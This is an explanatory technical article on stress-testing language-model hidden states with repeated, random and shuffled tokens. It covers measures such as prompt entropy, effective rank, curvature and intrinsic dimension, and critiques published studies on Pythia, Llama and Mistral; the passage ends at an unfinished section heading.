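# Stress-testing language-model representations with repeated and random tokens

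## How are tokens corrupted, and what inside the model is examined?

A language model takes in text as small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To do this, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in many stages. In a token-corruption test, researchers overwrite or rearrange a growing share of the tokens in an ordinary prompt, run the corrupted prompt through the same model, and record how the arrangement of the numbers changes at each stage.

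Corrupting tokens is useful because it lets the experimenter control what changes in a prompt and by how much. Two natural texts differ in many ways at once (topic, length, vocabulary, difficulty), so when a model represents them differently, it is hard to tell which difference is the cause.

Few groups have systematically tested model representations with corrupted tokens. In *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), Skean, Arefin and colleagues fed repetitive and random prompts to Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They published the experiment again in *Layer by Layer* (2025), a larger paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues shuffled prompts for three open models of about 7 to 8 billion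 parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B). For Llama alone, they also replaced words with random ones.

### From a prompt to a cloud of points

Tokens are pieces of text, such as whole words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks. Each model comes with a tokenizer, a fixed program that splits text into tokens from a set list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early open model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Pythia's is about the same size. A common word usually takes one token and a rare or misspelled one takes several, so corrupting the spelling of a text can change how many tokens it contains.

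The model first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. In Pythia, Llama and Mistral, copies of the same token have the same embedding wherever they appear in the prompt, because these models use position information only later.

The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which mixes in information from other tokens, and part from a small feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. The vector that represents one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and by convention the embedding counts as layer 0. The models that Viswanathan and colleagues used have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 1,024 tokens therefore yields 33 sets of 1,024 vectors, one for the embeddings and one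 for each layer.

Attention works as follows. The layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the output is

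softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

where d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into positive weights with a sum of one. M is the causal mask. It sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so that later tokens get a weight of zero and each token can draw only on itself and what came before.

Because of the causal mask, replacing the token at position 50 cannot change the hidden states of positions 1 to 49 at any layer, but it can change those from position 50 onward. At layer 0, only the hidden states of the replaced tokens change. A few layers up, an unreplaced word late in the prompt may also have a quite different hidden state, because the words before it are different. If an experimenter replaces each token with a probability of 10%, the first replacement comes on average at the tenth token, and any hidden state after it in the deeper layers may be affected.

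The mask also makes the first position unusual, because the token there can attend only to itself. Many tokenizers put an artificial beginning-of-sequence token in that position. Llama 3's does so by default, but Pythia's does not. Test designers have to decide whether to leave this token in place when corrupting the rest, and whether to include its hidden state in the measurement. These choices matter because the first token often has hidden-state values far larger than any other token's, and a single extreme point can dominate a measurement.

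A token cloud is the set of points formed by all hidden states of one prompt at one layer. A cloud in 4,096 dimensions can't be viewed directly, so researchers summarize it with a number. Prompt entropy measures how evenly the cloud spreads over its directions, intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions it fills locally, and curvature measures how sharply the path from token to token turns. The hidden states are easy to get from an open model. Skean and colleagues showed their conference audience a single option in a standard software library that returns them for every layer. Outsiders can't run the test on a closed commercial model that only accepts and returns text.

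Some papers use similar names for a different point cloud, built from the last token of each of many prompts rather than from every token of one prompt. Each point then represents a whole text. Viswanathan and colleagues built both kinds. When two papers both report an intrinsic dimension at layer 11, it is easy to miss that they may have used different kinds of cloud.

### The corruption rate

The basic test varies one parameter, the corruption rate p. The experimenter replaces each token of the prompt independently with probability p and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The experimenter then computes the chosen measure at each layer, averages it over many prompts, and plots the averages against layer number, with one curve for each value of p. The curve for p = 0 is the baseline for uncorrupted text. Any gap between it and the other curves is an effect of the corruption, but not necessarily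 of anything the model learned, because a prompt with fewer distinct tokens starts out with fewer distinct points.

Skean and colleagues applied this to 1,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. They dropped section headings and anything shorter than 30 tokens. Because each token is replaced or kept independently at random, the fraction replaced varies around p. At p = 0.5, a 30-token prompt has 15 replacements on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so two prompts at the same setting can differ noticeably. A 1,024-token prompt averages 512 replacements with a standard deviation of 16, so the relative variation is much smaller. The published curves average over the thousand prompts, which smooths out this variation but means they don't show the response for any single prompt.

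### Repetition, described in two ways

Under repetition, the replacement is a token already in the prompt, so the prompt stays the same length but becomes less varied. It should be clearer exactly which token is used.

In the main text of their 2024 paper, Skean and colleagues describe replacing tokens with "a fixed token from the prompt", but in the appendix they describe "sampling a random token from within the prompt". Taken literally, the appendix wording means drawing a new token for each replaced position, which would be a very different experiment.

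If the fixed token originally makes up a share f of the prompt, its expected share at corruption rate p is p + (1 − p)f, which rises steadily to 1. At p = 1, the prompt is that one token repeated throughout. If a new token is drawn for each corrupted position instead, each token is drawn in proportion to its frequency in the original prompt, so the expected frequencies stay the same at every p. Some words still disappear by chance. At p = 1, a word that occurred once in a long prompt has about a 37% chance of being absent. The result is a jumble of the original words with many of the rare ones missing, which is more like shuffled text than a single repeated word.

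The curves would differ depending on whether the replacement token is fixed or drawn afresh each time. With a fixed token, at least half the prompt is, on average, the same token at p = 0.5, and at p = 1 a model can tell the tokens apart only by position. With fresh draws, the upper half of the scale would be less extreme, and a fall in prompt entropy there would have to come mostly from scrambled order and a modest loss of variety.

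The examples in the appendix suggest that every replacement within a prompt uses the same token. The original sentence is about the first gold dollars and begins with the word "Mint". At p = 0.1, two words have been replaced with "Mint", and at p = 0.5, six have. Separate random draws from a Wikipedia passage would be very unlikely to produce the same word all eight times. The simplest explanation that fits all the evidence is that the researchers drew one random token for each prompt and used it for every replacement in that prompt. But because "Mint" is also the first word of the example, the code may instead always copy the opening token. The first position is unusual, so copying its token may not be equivalent to copying one from the middle.

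The conference version leaves it unclear whether each prompt uses one fixed token. In the main text, Skean and colleagues no longer mention a fixed token and say only that repeated tokens increase as p rises. The appendix keeps the sentence about a random token from within the prompt and the same "Mint" examples. One fixed token per prompt is the better-supported interpretation, but anyone who wants to reproduce the curves at high p would do well to run both interpretations.

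### Random substitution and random prompts

For random substitution, Skean and colleagues again replace each token with probability p, but they draw the replacement uniformly from the whole vocabulary. In their example, "salivary" and "NaCl" appear in the gold-dollar sentence at p = 0.1. At p = 1, only the length of the original remains.

Replacing tokens with uniformly random ones disrupts the prompt's meaning and also shifts it from common tokens to rare ones. English text relies heavily on a few hundred common words, while a uniform draw is as likely to produce "salivary" as "the". The tokens usually become more varied too. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a prompt of 1,024 uniformly drawn tokens contains only about ten pairs of matching tokens, whereas real prose of that length repeats many articles, prepositions and names. Drawing replacements in proportion to their frequency in ordinary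 text would separate the effect of lost meaning from the effect of rarer words, but neither version of the experiment includes that comparison.

In a related method, Skean and colleagues start without an original text and sample T tokens uniformly from Pythia's vocabulary. The result is the same kind of prompt as a WikiText prompt at p = 1. They vary the prompt's length rather than the amount of corruption, with T running from 64 to 1,024 in the published plot. Length has to be tested separately because some measures grow with the number of tokens even when nothing else about the text changes. They also ran random prompts of 512 tokens through versions of Pythia saved at successive points in its training, the only one of these experiments in which the input is fixed and the model varies.

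### Shuffling in blocks

Shuffling keeps every token and changes only the order. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffle texts from Pile-10K, a small sample of the Pile, which is a large training corpus drawn from 22 sources. They keep the 2,244 texts that have at least 1,024 tokens under every model's tokenizer and cut each one to its first 1,024 tokens. They then divide each text into 4^S equal blocks, with S from 0 to 5, and put the blocks in random order without changing the order inside each block. At S = 0 the text is intact. As S increases from 1 to 5, the blocks shrink from 256 tokens to 64, 16, 4 and finally single tokens.

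These steps disrupt the text very unevenly. A prompt of 1,024 tokens has 1,023 neighbouring pairs, and shuffling separates only the pairs that straddle a block boundary: 3 at S = 1, 15 at S = 2, 63 at S = 3, 255 at S = 4 and all 1,023 at S = 5, though a few may end up adjacent again by chance. Three quarters of the pairs therefore stay together even at S = 4. Viswanathan and colleagues measured the damage on 50 prompts with BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share. The score was 0.99 at S = 1, 0.86 at S = 3, 0.42 at S = 4 and 0.03 at S = 5, so most of the loss comes in the last two steps.

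The averages over all 2,244 prompts cover only intact and fully shuffled text. The plots showing all six levels of shuffling use a single prompt, a scientific preprint from the Pile.

For their other kind of cloud, made of last tokens, they use a much milder shuffle. They take 20 consecutive tokens near position 512 in each of the same texts, permute them, and keep only the hidden state of the token that ends up last. The shuffle therefore usually changes both the token that the point represents and the context before it.

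### Replacing words, and garbling letters

In an appendix, Viswanathan and colleagues add a substitution test on WikiText. They replace 10% of the words in a prompt with random ones, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, without changing the order. The test resembles Skean and colleagues' random substitution, but it replaces words rather than tokens. Because a word may take several tokens, the prompt's length in tokens can change. The replacements are also supposed to be unrelated in meaning to the original words, although the appendix specifies neither a word list nor a test of relatedness.

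Viswanathan and colleagues say this treatment leaves the syntactic skeleton intact. That is fair when 10% of the words are replaced. It can't be true at 100%, when none of the original words remain, unless the replacements match the originals in part of speech, and the researchers mention no such matching. Somewhere between those percentages, the test changes from one of odd words in a sound sentence to one of word lists.

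Corruption can also change characters within tokens. Skean and colleagues use a text-noising library to split words with stray spaces, to insert, delete, substitute or swap letters at random, and to simulate hitting neighbouring keys, each at a rate of 0.3. The tokenizer then splits the text differently, which changes the number of tokens and so the number of points in the cloud. Skean and colleagues therefore do not compute prompt entropy on garbled text. They make two garbled versions of the same prompt, average the hidden states of each into one vector, and measure how similar the two vectors are. This tests whether a representation survives typing errors, but it reveals little about the shape of the cloud.

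### One sentence through every recipe

The invented sentence below shows the differences. It has 16 words, 13 of them distinct, and for simplicity each word counts as one token. The replacement recipes overwrite the same eight positions, a corruption rate of 0.5.

| Recipe | Result | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the old cook gave the dog a bone and the cat a bowl of warm milk | 13 |
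| Repetition, one fixed token | the cook cook cook the cook a cook cook the cat cook cook of warm cook | 6 |
| Repetition, fresh draw each time | the warm cook the the bone a a cat the cat the gave of warm dog | 9 |
| Random substitution | the tariff cook Oslo the ism a quartz 1987 the cat pleth senate of warm ution | 14 |
| Random prompt, T = 16 | ledger ify Baltic ox seventeen urn pivot Kaz mel treaty glaze num hover Ponti slate cre | 16 |
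| Shuffling, 4 blocks of 4 | and the cat a the old cook gave bowl of warm milk the dog a bone | 13 |
| Shuffling, every word | milk the a warm cat of the gave bone old dog bowl a the and cook | 13 |
| Random word replacement | the legal cook velvet the Tuesday a algebra copper the cat monsoon verdict of warm harbour | 14 |
| Character noise | the odl cook gvae th e dog a bpne and the cat a bo wl of wa4m milk | depends on the tokenizer |

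The next table sets out which properties of a text come through each treatment. A local phrase here means a run of neighbouring tokens.

| Recipe | Length in tokens | Word frequencies | Word order | Local phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, one fixed token | kept | destroyed: one token takes over | kept among the survivors | lost as p rises |
| Repetition, fresh draw each time | kept | kept on average, minus some rare words | kept among the survivors | lost as p rises |
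| Random substitution | kept | destroyed: rare tokens crowd in | kept among the survivors | lost as p rises |
| Random prompt | set by the experimenter | uniform from the start | none to keep | none to keep |
| Shuffling in blocks | kept | kept exactly | destroyed between blocks | kept inside blocks |
| Shuffling, every token | kept | kept exactly | destroyed | destroyed |
| Random word replacement | can drift | destroyed | kept among the survivors | lost as the share rises |
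| Character noise | usually grows | whole words become fragments | mostly kept | partly broken |

Shuffling is the only treatment that leaves word frequencies unchanged, so it is the cleanest test of word order. Replacing tokens with a fixed token reduces variety, while replacing them with random tokens increases it. Both break up phrases at the same rate, so running both helps separate the effect of variety from the effect of lost meaning.

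The replacement rate p and the shuffling block size S are not directly comparable. Under replacement, a run of n tokens survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1 that is 81% for a pair and 59% for a five-token phrase, and at p = 0.5 it is 25% and 3%. Shuffling at S = 4 keeps 75% of pairs together, about the same as replacement at p = 0.13, but almost no five-token phrase survives because the blocks are only four tokens long. A curve plotted against S and one plotted against p can therefore both be smooth, or both have a kink, without the kinks marking the same amount of damage.

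## What do the measures record, and what would they show without a model?

Most measures of a token cloud change when the tokens are corrupted, even at layer 0, before any layer has acted. To tell how much of a published curve is due to the model, readers need the measure's definition and a baseline, which is the measure's value on the corrupted tokens themselves.

### Prompt entropy

Stack the hidden states of a prompt at one layer into a matrix Z, with one row for each of the N tokens and one column for each of the D numbers in a hidden state. The Gram matrix K = ZZᵀ is then an N × N table of dot products between every pair of tokens. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … show how much of the cloud's total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum, the trace of K, gives shares wᵢ that add up to one. Skean and colleagues define a family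 of entropies on these shares:

S_α(Z) = ln(Σ wᵢ^α) / (1 − α), with wᵢ = λᵢ / tr(K)

They mostly use order α = 1, where the formula becomes 0/0 and its limit is the familiar Shannon entropy:

S₁(Z) = −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ

If all the tokens point the same way, one share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If the N tokens have equal length and are all perpendicular to one another, every share is 1/N and the entropy is ln N, the largest possible value when D is at least N. Dividing by ln N puts prompts of different lengths on a scale from 0 to 1. Skean and colleagues also report normalised values. They don't give their divisor, but ln N is the natural choice.

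The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture than the entropy itself. Del Giudice (2020) explains this quantity, called effective dimensionality, as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would summarise the same structure. For instance, an entropy of 2.65 corresponds to about 14 such directions.

Small eigenvalues contribute less to the entropy at larger orders α, although Skean and colleagues write the opposite. Squaring a share of 0.01 shrinks it a hundredfold, while squaring a share of 0.5 only halves it. Entropy of order 2 is quicker to compute because it needs no eigenvalues, but it responds more strongly to a single dominant direction. Because the order changes how much weight each eigenvalue gets, curves of different orders shouldn't be compared.

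Prompt entropy also takes no account of word order. Permuting the rows of Z leaves the eigenvalues of K unchanged.

### Effective rank, and a bound that runs the other way

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its independent directions, however faint some of them are. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a version that can take fractional values, for use in signal processing. They take the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of a matrix, divide each by their sum to get shares qᵢ, and define

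erank(Z) = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

The result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

Effective rank differs from the exponential of prompt entropy because it computes shares from the singular values of Z, while prompt entropy uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Those eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, so a dominant direction gets a larger share in prompt entropy. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 1, the shares for effective rank are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 1.75. For prompt entropy, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the exponential of the entropy is 1.38.

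Skean and colleagues state the relation in the opposite direction. Their first theorem has effective rank as a lower bound, erank(Z) ≤ exp(S₁(Z)), and the example of 3 and 1 contradicts it. The slip is in the proof, which rescales both the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each set sums to one, and then still treats each eigenvalue as the square of the matching singular value. Both conditions can hold only when there is a single non-zero value. With the shares computed properly, the squared values are always at least as concentrated as the originals, so

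exp(S₁(Z)) ≤ erank(Z)

The two definitions agree when exp(S₁) is computed for Z and effective rank for ZZᵀ. The singular values of a Gram matrix are its eigenvalues, so exp(S₁(Z)) equals the effective rank of ZZᵀ, though not of Z.

The error doesn't affect the measured entropy curves, because computing them doesn't require the theorem. It does invalidate the conclusion Skean and colleagues draw from the theorem, that a large effective rank implies high entropy. High entropy guarantees a high effective rank, but a cloud can have a high effective rank and fairly low entropy. Skean and colleagues also call order-1 entropy equivalent to RankMe, a published score modelled on effective rank, in their 2024 paper. The general idea is the same, but the numbers differ because RankMe uses unsquared singular values.

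### What corruption does before the first layer

Take a prompt of 100 different tokens whose embeddings all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the entropy is ln 100 = 4.61. Now let one token take over a share p of the prompt. Its 100p identical rows form a block of ones in the Gram matrix, and such a block has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its size. The remaining 100(1 − p) tokens still contribute an eigenvalue of 1 each. After division by 100, the entropy is

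S₁ = −p ln p + (1 − p) ln 100

| Share held by one token | Prompt entropy | Divided by ln 100 | exp(entropy) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none repeated | 4.61 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.37 | 0.95 | 79.4 | 89.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.58 | 14.1 | 44.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(A corruption rate of 0.1 gives an expected share of 0.109, since the chosen token was already there once.)

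Entropy falls from its maximum to zero in this table, even though no model is involved. The last two columns also show that the two measures can differ widely. When half the prompt is one token, the cloud has an effective rank of about 45, while the exponential of its entropy is 14.

If the embeddings are perpendicular and of equal length, the eigenvalues are the number of times each token occurs, and prompt entropy at layer 0 is the Shannon entropy of the prompt's word frequencies. Random substitution raises this entropy, regardless of what the words mean, because real prose repeats words and so starts below the maximum. For example, a 100-token prompt that uses ten words five times each and fifty words once each has an entropy of 3.80. Replacing everything with 100 distinct random tokens raises it to 4.61.

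The next table shows the expected values for this more realistic prompt under three of the treatments. Repetition uses a single replacement token that appeared once in the original prompt, and random substitution uses new tokens that are all different.

| Corruption rate | Repetition, one fixed token | Random substitution | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
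| 0.5 | 2.36 | 4.35 | 3.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 4.59 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.61 | 3.80 |

(Shuffling has no corruption rate of this kind, but its column is constant however thoroughly one shuffles.)

The other reading of the repetition recipe is that each replaced position gets its own random draw. In that case, the expected entropy falls only to 3.47, even at a rate of 1. A published curve that falls close to zero at layer 0 would therefore show which recipe the experimenters used.

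Only a change beyond this baseline is evidence about the model. If repetition lowers entropy by 1.4 at layer 0 and by 1.4 at layer 12, the layers in between have preserved a difference that was already in the prompt. Shuffling is the easiest case to interpret because its baseline is exactly zero in Pythia, Llama and Mistral, so any difference in entropy between shuffled and intact text must come from the layers.

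Real embeddings often share a common component, so treating them as perpendicular is a simplification. If a shared offset makes up half of each vector's squared length, 100 distinct tokens could have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another. Their entropy would then be 2.97, compared with 4.61 for perpendicular embeddings. That is about the same entropy as if the embeddings were perpendicular but 43% of the tokens were identical. Skean and colleagues describe each eigenvalue as the variance along a principal direction, but that holds only if the embeddings average to zero, and their formula doesn't subtract the mean. Subtracting it first would raise the entropy in this example to ln 99, or 4.60. A single very large vector can distort the measure in a similar way.

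The practical baseline for a real model is the value measured at layer 0, which uses the actual embeddings. Comparing it with deeper layers takes care, because entropy can't fall below zero and, in many autoregressive transformers, prompt entropy drops in the middle layers even for clean text (the "compression valley"). If clean text has an entropy of 1.5 at some layer, a repeated prompt can be at most 1.5 lower there, however the model handles repetition. The gap between them may therefore shrink with depth only because clean-text entropy has fallen. Reporting both the difference and the ratio helps, and running an untrained copy of the same network would show how much of the remaining effect comes from training.

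Raw entropy would rise with prompt length even without a model. If each of N tokens is new and its vector is perpendicular to the rest, raw entropy is ln N, so each doubling of the prompt adds 0.69. Raw entropy rises from 4.16 at 64 tokens to 6.93 at 1,024. The 65th token adds 0.016 and the 1,025th adds 0.001, although both are equally new. The logarithm alone therefore produces diminishing returns in raw entropy, even without the decline in unique information per extra token that Skean and colleagues suggest occurs as prompts get longer.

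For random vectors, normalised entropy should stay nearly flat as the number of tokens grows. It falls slightly because random vectors aren't exactly perpendicular, and their overlaps add up as their number approaches the number of dimensions. A standard approximation from random-matrix theory puts the entropy of N random vectors in D dimensions at ln N − N/(2D), for N up to D. With Pythia-410M's 1,024-dimensional hidden states, entropy divided by ln N would fall from 0.99 at 64 tokens to 0.93 at 1,024. Skean and colleagues report that normalised entropy grows with length, though more slowly than raw entropy. If they divided by ln N, that growth would depart from the random baseline, but they don't show the curve.

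### Curvature

Curvature is the one measure here that depends directly on word order. Let zₖ be the hidden state of the kth token, and let vₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ be the step from it to the next. For a prompt of L tokens, the average curvature is

C = (1 / (L − 2)) Σ arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ), summed over k = 1 to L − 2

An angle of 0° means the path continues straight, and 180° means it doubles back. Skean and colleagues treat high curvature as a sign of local, token-by-token features and low curvature as a sign of features that span longer stretches of text.

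Without a model, the angle between successive steps is exactly 120° for any three different tokens whose embeddings are perpendicular and equal in length. The cosine is −1/2 because the middle token is the end of the first step and the start of the second. Meaningful prose with no nearby repeats would therefore give an angle of 120° at layer 0, as would a list of random words. Deeper layers should be judged by whether their paths are straighter than this, with angles below 120°.

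When the same token occurs twice in a row, the step between the copies has length zero at layer 0, so any angle involving that step is undefined. Suppose each position holds one fixed token with probability one half and otherwise a token that occurs nowhere else. Then three eighths of the angles are undefined, one eighth are 180° because the path goes from the fixed token to another token and straight back, and the remaining half are 120°.

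If the software leaves out the undefined angles, the average rises to 132°. Adding a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero instead turns every undefined angle into 90° and lowers the average to about 116°. Whether repetition raises or lowers curvature at layer 0 therefore depends on how the code handles undefined angles, which papers seldom report.

The example also limits the claim by Skean and colleagues that entropy, curvature and robustness to typing errors all reflect how the Gram matrix distributes variance. The full Gram matrix, with its rows in order, determines curvature, but its eigenvalues alone do not. Entropy depends only on the eigenvalues, so reordering a prompt with repeated words can change its curvature while leaving its entropy exactly the same.

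### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension estimates, from a sample of points, how many independent directions there are to move in along the surface where the points lie. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but an ant walking on it can move in only two, so the paper's intrinsic dimension is two. This measure is more local than entropy, which describes the whole set of points at once and would count the folds as extra directions.

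The TwoNN estimator uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly around a given point in d dimensions, the number within a radius r grows as r^d. For a given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds m is then m^(−d), for any m ≥ 1.

In high dimensions most of the volume of a ball is near its surface, so the two distances tend to be close. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. As Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, set it out, the estimate comes from the observed distribution F of the ratios:

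d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ

In practice, this means plotting −ln(1 − F) against ln μ for all the points and taking the slope of the line.

GRIDE, which Viswanathan and colleagues use for their main results, generalises this to neighbours further out. It takes the ratio μ of the distance to the n₂-th neighbour to the distance to the n₁-th, and chooses the d that makes the observed ratios most likely under the density

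f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / ( μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) )

where B is the beta function, a constant once n₁ and n₂ are set. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 the expression reduces to TwoNN. Viswanathan and colleagues set n₂ to twice n₁ and call n₂ the range scaling. Their usual choice is 4, which compares the fourth neighbour with the second.

Both estimators divide by a distance, and at the embedding layer many of those distances are zero because words repeat. The nearest neighbour of one "the", for example, is another "the". In the 100-token prompt used above, half the tokens belong to words that occur five times. Each of these tokens has four neighbours at distance zero, so the ratio is 0/0 for both TwoNN and GRIDE at scaling 4. A word that occurs exactly twice gives TwoNN an infinite ratio, which reduces a maximum-likelihood estimate to zero.

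All the usual ways of handling duplicates affect the measurement. Deleting them removes the repetition that the test adds, and at p = 1 it leaves a single point. Adding a little random noise separates the copies, but the noise fills every available dimension, so a cluster of identical tokens can appear to have thousands of dimensions. Viswanathan and colleagues include the embedding layer (layer 0) in their plots and do not discuss duplicates, so it is safer to ignore their values at that layer.

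From layer 1 on, context moves the copies apart and the ratios become finite. In the lowest layers, the copies of a common word are probably still one another's nearest neighbours, in which case the estimate partly reflects how context spreads out the copies of a few frequent words. Random substitution breaks up those clusters, so it can change the estimate there for reasons unrelated to lost meaning. Shuffling avoids this problem at the embedding layer because it leaves the set of points, including duplicates, unchanged.

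The perpendicular embeddings used for entropy can't provide a baseline for estimated dimension. They are all equally far apart, so every ratio of distances is 1 and the estimated dimension is infinite. For replacement tests, a researcher would need a synthetic point cloud with a known dimension and the same pattern of near-duplicates.

TwoNN-type estimates are less precise for shorter prompts. If the ratios were independent, as GRIDE assumes, an estimate from N points would have a relative standard error of about 1/√N, which is 3% for 1,024 tokens and 18% for 30, the shortest prompts in the WikiText tests. Viswanathan and colleagues recommend at least about 500 tokens. Janapati and Ji used 5,000 points to keep TwoNN stable, although their points are the last tokens of 5,000 separate prompts.

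Adding tokens also does little to shrink the neighbourhoods. With N tokens in d dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as N^(−1/d), so in ten dimensions, going from 100 tokens to 1,000 shortens it by only about a fifth. For prompts of this size, a "local" neighbourhood therefore covers a fair part of the point cloud.

**Scale.** The estimated dimension also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, just as a rope is a three-dimensional object up close but looks like a line from across a field. Viswanathan and colleagues tested scalings from 2 to 256 on one prompt and chose 4 on that basis. At a scaling of 256, each neighbourhood covers a quarter of a 1,024-token prompt. In six prompts, they found that the density around a typical token stayed roughly constant out to about 20 neighbours, which supports small scalings and counts against the largest ones.

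They also tested the TwoNN assumption by checking whether the plot of ratios forms a straight line, which it did for the prompt they examined. With the second and fourth neighbours the line bent, and they concluded that a more sophisticated test was needed. However, the line should bend even if the points are perfectly uniform. Under the GRIDE density at scaling 4, the probability that a ratio exceeds μ is 3μ^(−2d) − 2μ^(−3d), and the logarithm of this isn't a straight line. The bend is therefore not evidence for or against the scaling they used.

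Different estimators agree on trends better than on values. Viswanathan and colleagues found the same qualitative pattern with two other estimators, one based on the shape of small simplices and one on distances within tight neighbourhoods. Janapati and Ji compared TwoNN with an older maximum-likelihood estimator that uses 50 neighbours and found a correlation of 0.7, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Intrinsic dimensions from different papers, such as 12 in one and 18 in another, can be compared only if the estimator, the scale and the number of points are the same.

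### Comparing clean and corrupted states directly

Everything so far gives one number per cloud. Two clouds can have the same entropy and look nothing alike, so it also makes sense to compare them directly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to do so. Let X hold the clean hidden states at one layer and Y the corrupted ones, with matching rows for matching positions, and subtract from each column its average. Then

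CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as treating the two centred Gram matrices as long lists of numbers and taking the cosine between them. A value of 1 means that the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both clouds. Rotating a cloud or scaling it up doesn't affect the result.

CKA compares patterns of similarity between token vectors rather than the vectors themselves, so it can be high even when two prompts share no tokens. In the prompt of 100 distinct tokens, replacing shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with one repeated token gives values of 0.75, 0.28 and 0.18 at layer 0. Replacing any number of tokens with new, distinct ones gives exactly 1, because the token vectors are all perpendicular to one another both before and after. In the prompt with repeated words, replacing every token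 still gives 0.58. A CKA of 0.6 between a clean and a randomised prompt would therefore not be evidence that the model had recovered anything. Most of this false agreement comes from each token's similarity with itself, which a common correction leaves out.

The average cosine between each clean hidden state and its corrupted counterpart usefully complements CKA. At layer 0, if the embeddings are perpendicular, it equals the share of tokens left unchanged. Both measures need matching positions, so they suit corruptions that replace tokens. With shuffled text, the experimenter must first decide whether to pair tokens by position or by identity. Neither Skean and colleagues nor Viswanathan and colleagues used CKA in their corruption tests, so the published evidence shows how the shape of the cloud of hidden states changes but little about where individual tokens move within it.

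Skean and colleagues use three scores in their test with typing errors. InfoNCE is a training loss that is low when two garbled versions of a prompt are closer to each other than to other prompts. DiME compares the correct pairs with randomly mismatched ones. LiDAR takes 16 garbled versions of each prompt and measures how tightly they cluster. Shared words also improve these scores at layer 0, since two garbled versions of one passage usually have many intact words in common.

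Surprisal, finally, is about the model's predictions rather than its geometry. The average over a prompt is

−(1/N) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257, no predictor can average below ln 50,257, or 10.82, however good it is. For one token repeated throughout, even a crude predictor that always expects the previous token again can get close to zero. Corruption therefore moves surprisal and entropy in the same direction, up for random substitution and down for repetition, and a correlation between the two across such prompts would appear even if the model's geometry had no influence on its predictions.

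## What does repetition do to a model's layers?

Skean and colleagues report that prompt entropy in Pythia-410M falls as repeated tokens make up more of the prompt, most sharply in the middle layers. They plot the result as curves and don't give a figure for the size of the fall. In their view, the model detects the repeated pattern and discards the redundant information.

Two simpler explanations are also possible. A prompt with fewer distinct tokens has lower entropy at layer 0, before any layer has acted, and the layers may preserve that difference. In many transformers, the middle layers also have low entropy on any text, because one token's vector is so much longer than the rest that it dominates the measurement.

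### How much the middle layers could add

Complete repetition can't show whether the middle layers behave differently from the others. If every token in a Pythia prompt is the same and no beginning-of-sequence token comes first, all the embeddings are identical. Attention then averages identical vectors at every position, so it returns the same result whatever the attention weights are. Token position makes no difference, because in Pythia it affects only those weights. The hidden states therefore stay identical and prompt entropy is zero at every layer, whether or not the model is trained. If clean text has higher entropy at layer 0 than in the middle layers, complete repetition lowers entropy more at layer 0 than in the middle.

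In the fixed-token version of the test, any special response of the middle layers must therefore appear at intermediate values of p. Skean and colleagues don't compare the fall at a middle layer with the fall at layer 0, and they don't report a repetition test on an untrained copy of Pythia.

Averaging over prompts can also hide two groups. In their 2024 paper, Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy in some middle layers of transformers clusters around two values, most clearly for prompts from a medical chatbot dataset. They found no explanation for the split in prompt length, content or overlap with the training data. If average entropy is lower under repetition, it could be because every prompt's entropy drops a little or because more prompts fall into the lower group. Plotting the entropy of each prompt would show which.

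### Massive activations and the compression valley

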